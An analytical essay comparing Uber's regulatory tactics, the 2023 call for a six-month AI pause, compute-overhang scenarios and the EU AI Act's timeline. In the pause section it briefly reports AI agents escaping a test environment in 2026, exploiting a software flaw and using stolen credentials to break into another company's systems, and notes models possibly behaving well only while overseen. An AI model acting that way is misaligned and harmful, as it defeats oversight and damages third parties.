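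A regulatory entrepreneur typically starts trading in a legal grey area without asking permission. Most large American cities required taxis to have a special licence, often a costly "medallion" in very limited supply. Uber argued that these rules did not apply to it because it was a technology company connecting passengers with independent drivers. It ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city, and paid drivers' fines in Paris. The law professor Kang writes in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that Uber first lobbied cities to prosecute its rival Lyft for using unlicensed drivers, then launched the same kind of service in 2012. Uber also built software that hid its cars from officials' phones.

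The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. Uber expanded from 60 cities to 250 between 2013 and 2014. In some places it cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. Barry and Pollman cite figures from 2015 that put its losses at $470 million on revenue of $410 million. Despite these losses, Uber was gaining passengers who might defend it against politicians.

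When regulators do act, Uber asks its users for support. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed Uber's petition against a restrictive bill in its first hour, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

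### When a company can grow too big to ban

Few companies can do this. Barry and Pollman argue that the business must be able to add users quickly and cheaply, which suits software and rules out anything that needs slow construction or individual service. It must also have regular contact with its users and preferably know where they live, so that it can direct their complaints to the right politician. Finally, it needs broad appeal, because American policy responds most to the wishes of the well-off, but a campaign also needs sympathetic supporters, such as Uber drivers who said the work had saved their homes.

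Whether a company will release a product before the law can stop it depends as much on the law as on the business. A company can treat a modest fine as a running cost, but executives are more cautious if they might go to prison. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some US states, which has made mobile payment companies more careful.

City and state rules are easier to challenge than national ones because they can change faster, the political campaigns cost less, and a company can choose where to fight. When Portland, Oregon, resisted Uber, the company opened in the surrounding suburbs, then launched in the city before officials had approved the service. It is much harder to put similar pressure on a national government from neighboring countries. Federal Express did win deregulation of air cargo from Congress in 1977, a year after it began to lobby hard, but its largest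 competitor had changed sides and the head of the regulatory agency was an ally.

Popularity also helps a company much more with elected politicians than with judges. Napster had millions of users when it lost its copyright case in federal court. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt after failing to persuade Congress or the federal regulator to rescue it. Kang makes the related point that a mayor may drop a case that would lose votes, but a competitor who can sue has no reason to care how popular the defendant is.

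### New York, 2015 to 2018

New York was Uber's largest American market. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing companies to 1% during a year-long study of traffic. The city then had about 12,600 ride-hailing cars, so the limit would have allowed roughly 126 more.

Uber responded by claiming in television advertisements that the plan would destroy 10,000 jobs. It also added a "de Blasio" feature to its app, which purported to show the service under the mayor's plan and consistently displayed a 25-minute wait. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. On 22 July, the eve of the council's vote, the city withdrew the cap and settled for a four-month study, as WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* (2015) reported.

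By 2018 the number of ride-hailing cars in New York City had risen more than sixfold, to about 80,000. The city had about 14,000 yellow cabs, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses*. The total number of for-hire vehicles, including traditional car services, rose more slowly, from 63,000 to just over 100,000, so many of the apps' new cars had probably already been working for other companies. The price of a taxi medallion fell from more than $1 million in 2013 to less than $200,000 in 2016.

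Uber was much larger in 2018 than in 2015, but its size was not enough to prevent new restrictions. On 8 August 2018 the New York City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire licences for 12 months, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. A second measure in the package guaranteed drivers a minimum wage (Axios, *NYC votes to cap ride-hailing cars and set minimum driver wage*, 2018). The city later extended the freeze.

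Uber's growth had helped its opponents. WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles. What's Changed?*, a New York Times report, cites a study that found for-hire cars drove empty 40% of the time in the central business district. Subway ridership had fallen, and the transport authority partly blamed the cars. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves within several months, and friends and relatives said the drivers had been struggling to earn a living against so much competition. Uber had also damaged its own reputation, drawing public complaints about discrimination and a #DeleteUber campaign in 2017.

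The council also designed the cap so that passengers would lose nothing immediately. Corey Johnson, the council's speaker, pointed out whenever he discussed the bill that the number of cars on the road would not change. Johnson had opposed a cap in 2015 and now said, "I was wrong." A limit on new AI training would have the same political advantage, because it would not immediately take anything away from users.

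Uber still gained a great deal from the three-year delay, which secured its place in the city. It lost control over how much further it could grow, but the council froze the fleet at its new size and did not try to cut it back to 12,600.

### Where fast growth failed

Uber and Lyft lost a dispute with Austin, Texas, over fingerprint checks on drivers. The companies ran television advertisements with the plea "Don't take Uber away", and Uber offered a horse-drawn carriage in its app to mock a council member's supposedly old-fashioned rules. In May 2016 voters sided with the city by 56% to 44%, and both companies left.

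Three-quarters of Austin's residents commuted by car, and relatively few depended on ride-hailing. Surveys found that most people had little trouble after the companies left, partly because smaller competitors accepted the city's rules and took over the business. Miami-Dade County, by contrast, had more than 10,000 Uber drivers when the company threatened to leave in January 2016, and the sponsor of the restrictive bill withdrew it within days. Kang attributes the difference largely to how much each place relied on the service. The Texas legislature later overrode Austin's rules.

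Electric scooter companies grew even faster than Uber. Bird and Lime reached 125 cities and more than 10 million rentals in about a year. This growth brought them many occasional customers, but it also annoyed many people who had never rented a scooter and had to walk around them or tripped over them on the pavement. When the companies shut down their scooters in Santa Monica and urged customers to protest, the city did not give way. Other cities limited the number of scooters and impounded some of them.

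### The democratic objection and Kang's reply

Critics object that companies like Uber take a decision away from the public. Elected governments made the taxi rules, and a company that ignores them puts its own policy into practice before any debate begins. The economist Benjamin Edelman wrote that Uber's business model was "predicated on breaking the law". When the company then campaigns for public support, it can also mislead people, since it controls the app and chooses what its users see.

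Barry and Pollman share some of these worries. They point out that companies seek rules that suit them, which may not be the rules that serve the public. Economists liked the competition that Uber brought to the taxi trade, but Uber also lobbied for lower insurance requirements and less rigorous background checks. The carmaker Tesla fought state laws that required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. New Jersey then changed its law in a way that in practice helped only Tesla, and limited it to four dealerships.

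Kang replies that defying a rule can force a government to reconsider it. Many taxi rules dated from the 1930s, when cities wanted to limit an oversupply of cabs, and by the 2010s they mainly protected the owners of medallions. New York had added only about a thousand medallions in 75 years. Passengers had little reason to campaign against the rules, because each lost only a little and most had never tried an alternative. If Uber had obeyed San Francisco's order to stop, few people would have known what the service was like. Kang likens the result to a referendum, in which people try the service and then tell politicians whether they want it.

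He does not expect the company to win every time. Airbnb, the home-rental company, used similar tactics in New York, but residents came to blame it for higher rents and noisy visitors, and the city enforced strict limits on short-term rentals.

Kang's reply works best when the public can still say no after the trial. New Yorkers could freeze Uber's fleet in 2018 because the city issued the licences. A vote against PGP would not have removed the existing copies. His reply is also weaker when a product benefits some people and harms others. Taxi drivers could at least vote in New York, but people outside a jurisdiction have no say. Barry and Pollman give the example of a town that relaxes its pollution rules to please a local company while the dirty water flows downstream to other towns.

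### What carries over to AI

Chatbots fit the business side of Barry and Pollman's account well, because a developer can add users quickly, contact them through the app and appeal to both rich and poor. A ban on chatbots would probably provoke protests like those Uber organised. But Austin's experience suggests that users will defend a type of service more than a particular company. If a law set safety requirements that only some AI developers could meet, the rest might threaten to withdraw, but their customers might switch to the developers that complied.

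PGP is the closer precedent for an open-weight model because nobody can withdraw either one after its release. A government that regrets the release can still punish people for using or sharing the weights. Other people can also modify the model, just as volunteers rewrote most of Zimmermann's original code. However, PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, while the largest AI models need expensive hardware to run at a useful speed. A government could therefore make a large model harder to use by restricting the companies that rent out such hardware, even though the weights would remain in circulation.

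The comparison is weakest for training AI models. One programmer wrote the first version of PGP with no money, and volunteers in several countries could carry on if prosecutors stopped him. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need large data centres with specialised chips. An authority would therefore have to find far fewer people to prevent the next frontier model than to prevent the next version of PGP.

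AI's possible harms also reach well beyond its users. Uber's harms fell mostly on people in the same city, who could see the traffic and complain to their council. A cyberattack or biological weapon made with an AI model could hurt people in countries that had never allowed the model. Satisfied customers are poor evidence about such a risk, because the product may work well for them until the disaster happens.

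The strictest AI proposals would also remove most of the legal conditions that helped Uber. The bill from Sanders and Casar would apply nationwide and threaten violators with prison, so developers could not choose a friendlier city or treat the penalty as a business expense. Before the bill passed, however, developers would be dealing with Congress, and elected politicians are the audience most responsive to popularity. The leading AI companies also have far more money for a national campaign than Uber had in 2015.

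### The record

| | PGP | Uber in New York |
|---|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | January 1991, in a non-binding Senate resolution | Mid-2015, when the mayor proposed a cap |
| When it became binding | Never; separate export controls already applied | August 2018, about three years later |
| What developers built or released in between | PGP in June 1991, and a much improved version in September 1992 | About 67,000 more ride-hailing cars across all companies |
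| Whether that changed the outcome | Public opposition defeated the resolution, but the release made PGP impossible to withdraw | Partly: the larger fleet stayed, but its growth helped to bring about the cap |

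## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023 would have applied to AI models that nobody had yet built. Unlike Uber, which its passengers had defended, these models had no customers to defend them. Even so, the pause did not happen, and no government tried to impose it.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter became public two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to immediately stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not pause, the signatories wanted governments to make them.

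The Future of Life Institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. Outside experts would check that developers followed them, and the protocols were supposed to ensure that compliant systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would meanwhile work on making existing models more accurate and easier to interpret. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content and legal liability for harm. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had already come.

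The open letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. It also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by training compute and forbidding training runs above a threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so regulators would have needed its cooperation or a good estimate.

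### Who signed and what they hoped for

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and engineers at Meta and Google were among the first, according to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also signed. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had advised the institute's staff on the text. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before the staff could check them.

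The institute hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on safer ways to proceed. It thought they might welcome it, since a joint promise would relieve the pressure each felt to keep up with the rest. Its precedent was the 1970s halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, which ended after biologists agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The institute admitted that its wider reforms would take longer than six months.

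Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, later told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, which AIPressRoom reposted, he said its main goal was to let people voice their fears about AI without ridicule, and he thought it had achieved this.

The blogger Scott Alexander was harsher, calling the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it" in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. He thought people signed it to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it.

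### Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME, he predicted that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought that learning to build it safely could easily take 30 years, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. He believed a six-month pause would hardly help, though he preferred it to no pause.

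Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute used in training, then lower the cap as methods improved. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, its members should be willing to destroy the data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

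Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons and had meant that members should not back down if a nuclear power threatened to retaliate. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and none has done so.

### The first replies

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded the day the letter became public. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he wrote that the signatories had no evidence that models like GPT-4 posed an existential threat. He argued that the greater risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve healthcare or prevent accidents, and warned that a pause would help China.

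GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe, so Castro's confidence about that generation of models was justified. The same confidence is harder to justify for the models of 2026. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment that July, they found an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Castro, now ITIF's president, still opposes a ban and considers many of the worst risks speculative. But his statement for ITIF (2026) also urges Congress to strengthen federal work on AI safety, testing and security, which he did not mention in 2023.

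Adam Thierer replied a week later in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, written with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of Brookings. They describe a visit to the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors were using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early. They argue that such uses will take years to spread. In the meantime, they say, existing civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and courts can deal with most problems, and governments can write new rules when actual harms appear. They also warn against trusting rivals to stop, noting that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons.

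If medical uses take years to spread, however, a six-month halt to training larger models would not delay them much. The EU and several American states have since decided that they need specific laws for the most capable models, in addition to existing law.

Thierer was blunter on his blog, the Technology Liberation Front, where he called the reaction to AI a "technopanic". He quoted Bloomberg's editors, who thought a six-month pause would make little difference but feared it would grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress". Demands have grown since then. The institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter. But the pause never happened, so it cannot have caused this growth. The signatures are also evidence against Bostrom's worry that an ignored call for a pause would discredit the people who made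 it.

Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* objects that developers would need almost perfect foresight to be confident, before building a system, that its effects will be good. Forecasters have wrongly predicted mass famine in the 1970s, colonies on the moon and millions of driverless cars. It concludes that people learn by trial and error, and that OpenAI was right to release weaker models first. This is a good case for releasing AI in small steps, but poor forecasting is not evidence that AI is safe. Trial and error also works only if people survive their errors, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would.

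In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create a body to license AI developers. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake* (2023) proposed instead that Congress pause AI legislation for at least a year. It argued that senators at Altman's hearing had kept comparing AI with social media, which suggested that they did not yet understand AI. It also argued that rules written that month might be obsolete by the end of the month, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competitors, especially open-source ones.

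More than three years after the 2023 call for a pause, Congress has not passed a law limiting the training or release of frontier models. This left the issue to the EU, the states and, in 2026, the Trump administration.

### Nora Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

In September 2023 people who worried about AI risk held an online debate about pausing AI development, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten. One participant, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She expected it to weaken safety research, move development to less careful places and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards.

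Safety researchers learn by testing a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Belrose argued that if they could use nothing stronger than GPT-4, they could only speculate about the problems of stronger models. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no comparable systems to study and, in her opinion, produced theories that were mostly useless or misleading. Others in the debate defended some of that early work.

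Her view that strong models help safety research now has some support. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers safety research far more productive with today's models than it was a few years ago. That makes 2023 look like a poor time to pause, but it does not rule out pausing later. Alexander describes a "surgical pause" just before AI becomes dangerous, which resembles the late pause that Bostrom favours. Such a pause would be hard to time because developers may not recognise when AI is about to become dangerous.

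Belrose was also optimistic about how well existing methods controlled AI. Companies had trained chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and she thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned with its developers' wishes as anyone could expect. Critics replied that a model might behave well only while people had power over it. The 2026 escape shows that good behavior in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do on a long task, though it doesn't settle whether the agents had hostile aims.

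Her argument about location assumed that a pause would not cover the whole world. Companies could rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers might be the first to leave, and other governments would try to attract them. The institute had answered that six months was too short for rivals to catch up. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in 2026 that the leading country was four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. This broadly supports the institute's answer, since a six-month pause might use up much of the lead without ending it. No country has paused, so nobody knows how many researchers would move.

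Belrose also worried that the government power needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Alexander considers this far-fetched, because treaties that governments dislike usually go unsigned or fail. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that restrictions on other technologies have not required a global police state.

### Compute overhang, step by step

The sudden jump that Belrose feared would come from compute overhang, the gap that can open during a pause between the most powerful model developers have trained and the most powerful one they could train if the rules allowed it. The wider the gap, the further AI can advance at once when the rules loosen.

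Two trends would widen it. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and researchers also find methods that achieve the same result with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), by a MIRI researcher, cites estimates that these methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose the largest training run uses 100 units of compute, and governments forbid anything larger for a year:

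1. Companies keep buying chips. At the usual rate of growth, the leading company ends the year with enough for a run of 400 units.
2. Researchers keep improving their methods on smaller models. Using the lowest estimate, each unit now does the work of three, so 400 units are worth 1,200 of the old ones.
3. The pause ends, and the company trains a model with 12 times the effective compute of its predecessor.

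Without the pause, the company would have reached 1,200 units on the same date, but it could also have trained a model of about 350 units after six months and corrected any faults it found before going further.

The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what continues to improve:

| Length of pause | Chips and methods improve | Only methods improve | Neither improves |
|---|---|---|---|
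| 6 months | 3.5 times | 1.7 times | No jump |
| 1 year | 12 times | 3 times | No jump |
| 2 years | 144 times | 9 times | No jump |

The 2023 proposal belongs in the first row because it would have limited large training runs but not chip production or most research. Using 3.5 times the compute makes a model better, but by less than a factor of 3.5, because each further gain takes more compute than the last. If methods improve at the highest estimated rate, though, better methods alone would multiply effective compute almost eightfold in six months.

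Belrose used a slower-growing measure of hardware, performance per dollar, which had doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, hardware improves by only about 15% in six months. Most of the growth in training compute comes from companies spending more, so the overhang depends heavily on whether they keep buying chips during a pause.

### When overhang fails to appear

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a jump. First, the restriction must end suddenly, or developers must evade it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it. Regulators could prevent a sudden end by raising the limit in stages. In the example above, they might allow a model of 350 units and have it tested for several months before permitting one of 1,200.

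Developers might also be unable to catch up fully. They learn to manage very large training runs partly by doing smaller ones first. New models also bring in revenue and investment, so a company that cannot release them may have less to spend on chips.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts also looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds then rose quickly for two years but never quite reached the earlier trend. No other case showed an outside interruption followed by faster growth.

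The group suggests that most bans last or give way to strict rules, that investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and that the field's suppliers lose an important customer. These explanations apply better to a long ban than to a six-month pause with a fixed end, since few investors would abandon AI for so short a time. They also create a problem for critics who fear both overhang and a permanent pause, because the same pause cannot both end suddenly and last forever. Critics can still reasonably worry about both before they know which will happen.

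A limit on chips could also slow research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The "only methods improve" column in the table above would then overstate the jump. The model assumes that AI cannot cause runaway progress by improving its own software, one of the main things supporters of a pause fear.

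Barnett argues that governments would have to restrict some AI research directly to make a halt last more than a few months, because better methods would otherwise undermine any fixed compute limit. He thinks governments could track new chips fairly easily, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Checking what researchers are working on would be much harder and might require regular interviews with them.

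Growing compute also makes an agreement more fragile the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and assumes that the trailing country would at first need 12 months to catch up. After both had complied for two years, it would need less than six months, so if one country broke the agreement, the other would have less time to respond.

Gan questions whether faster progress after a pause is always more dangerous. Gan divides the risk of losing control of AI into "state hazard", which accumulates for as long as a dangerous model is in use, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger model. A developer that pauses early waits while its model is still fairly safe, then resumes with more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous levels in less time.

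In Gan's scenario, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because a dangerous model remains in use during the pause. These figures rest on judgments rather than measurements, and on the assumption that a rapid advance is no riskier than a slow one of the same size. That assumption conflicts with Belrose's objection that developers make more mistakes when they advance too quickly to learn from them.

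### What happened in the following six months

No leading laboratory paused. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released the open-weight Llama 2. None of these was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so they probably fell within the letter's limit. Google said in May that it was also training Gemini, which probably did exceed the limit. In December the company reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

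OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter's signatories asked for, though not because of the letter. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. This fits a criticism, reported by Alexander, that laboratories needed more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. Tegmark blamed competition for the companies' refusal to stop, telling The Guardian that they were in a "race to the bottom".

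Governments had little time and no law designed to impose a pause. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when the proposed six months ended. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT that spring, but it used privacy law against an existing product. A legislature could have imposed a six-month pause later, but there was no agreement on what a pause should achieve, and opponents were warning that China would not join.

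The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) reports that officials responded with a stronger draft of the EU law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The institute acknowledged in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between the companies had, if anything, intensified.

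The proposal never became law, so the laboratories did not need to hurry to defeat it, but their progress has made its original terms much harder to adopt. In 2023 a limit at GPT-4's level would have affected only future models, but today it would prevent companies from updating or replacing many of the models their customers use.

### The record

| | The six-month pause |
|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | March 2023, in the open letter |
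| When it became binding | Never |
| What developers built or released in between | PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 within six months, with Gemini in training; many models more powerful than GPT-4 since |
| Whether that changed the outcome | No: the companies declined to pause and no government tried to make them, though a limit at GPT-4's level would now be far more disruptive |

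## The European Union's AI Act: a slow general law and faster narrow bans

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, the European Union had already been working on a general AI law for almost two years. Parts of that law, the AI Act, will not apply until August 2028, more than seven years after the work began. European authorities have restricted particular AI products within months, and in as little as ten days.

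### The calendar of the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to agree on a text. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It prohibited a few uses and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that helps police judge whether someone will reoffend. Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, meet data-quality standards and assess their own compliance before selling the systems. The Act presumes that systems outside its listed categories are low-risk, as Verfassungsblog points out.

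The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added a separate set after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They were still arguing about the most capable models in the last weeks of negotiation, in December 2023. AI companies had lobbied to keep such models out of the law.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the dates of the first three stages below. The last two stages have the revised dates that legislators set in 2026.

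| Part of the Act | Applies from | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions, on certain manipulative and surveillance practices | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as employment and border control | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
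| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

People were discussing European AI rules before 2021, so most of these figures slightly understate the lead time. The figures for general-purpose models overstate it, because the original draft did not cover those models. Counting from ChatGPT's release, their developers had 2 years and 8 months before the duties applied, and 3 years and 8 months before anyone could enforce them.

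Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could only deal with companies informally. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code of practice, but the EU still spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Since August, companies have risked a fine simply for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

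The Act requires developers of the most powerful frontier models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control, but it does not pause or forbid training. Its closest equivalent to a ban is the Commission's power to tell a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. The Act's timeline therefore shows only how long the EU takes to regulate AI, and a ban on training would probably have met more resistance.

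### The Digital Omnibus and the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were central to the 2021 proposal, and most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. At first the main opponents were large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. European governments and companies joined them in the summer of 2025. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland raised the idea of a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years.

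On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies and associations, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the high-risk duties and on the duties for general-purpose models, which were then a month away. According to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025), they argued that companies needed time to implement the rules reasonably and that the EU should use the delay to simplify them further. They also wanted practical standards in place before enforcement began.

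The Commission refused any grace period or pause, as The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported, and the duties for general-purpose models began that August. But on 19 November the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a bill that would amend several parts of the Act and delay its duties for high-risk systems.

Parliament and the Council now had to change the law before the old deadline arrived. A round of talks failed in late April 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, and machinery was exempted after lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

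The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Omnibus, gives the official reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs without good reason. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presented the Omnibus as a way to make Europe more competitive.

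This delay has a good practical justification, since a manufacturer cannot easily prove that a product meets an unfinished standard. But companies gained the extra time because of administrative failures that made the standards and authorities late, not by deploying AI so widely that the EU no longer dared to regulate it.

They also got less than the two-year delay they had asked for. The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products, and the developers of general-purpose models got no comparable postponement. Legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another law.

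The Act does give companies one reason to move quickly. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. A lift manufacturer might benefit for years, whereas a software company that rebuilds its product every few months would soon lose the exemption. The exemption is of little use to a developer that wants to replace its model with a much more capable one.

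The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Lawmakers had a narrower task and a deadline that would pass whether or not they acted. A legislature's usual pace is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can act when delay has immediate consequences.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. On 20 March 2023 it received a report of a data breach that had affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) dates the resulting order against OpenAI to 30 March. The Garante announced it the next day.

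The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI could not comply while offering them ChatGPT. The Garante relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities temporarily limit or ban the use of personal data. It accused OpenAI of breaking several GDPR rules, including those on the legal basis for using data, what companies must tell people, and children.

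In April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) also required OpenAI to plan age checks to keep out children under 13, and teenagers without parental consent. By 15 May the company had to start a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web to explain how it used personal data to train its algorithms. OpenAI satisfied the regulator early, and Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, four weeks after the suspension.

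The Garante could act in ten days because the law it needed was already in force. The GDPR, which had applied since 2018 after years of negotiation, gave an existing agency power over an existing kind of harm. Developers who hope to outpace a restriction therefore have to consider current laws as well as the bills in Parliament. ChatGPT was already very popular, but an unelected regulator had less reason than a mayor to worry about annoying its users.

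The four-week suspension did not limit what OpenAI could build. The conditions concerned privacy and age, so the company could meet them without making its model less capable, and it could still train new ones in the United States. The suspension did nothing about dangerous capabilities, because existing law works quickly only against the harms it was written to prevent.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

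Nudification apps use AI to turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude or sexual images. At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made such images of people without their consent, and many of the images circulated on Musk's social network, X. In mid-January, members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudification apps under the AI Act, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). X announced changes, but they did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant.

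EU law had dealt with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and a chance to fill it with the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus two months before the scandal, and it had to pass by August to postpone the high-risk duties. Legislators added the ban to the bill, which extended the AI Act's list of prohibitions while relaxing another part of the Act.

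The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The lead time was about ten and a half months, the last four of which were a waiting period after the Omnibus entered into force. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In June, Soares's *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported doubts about how the authorities would apply the ban.

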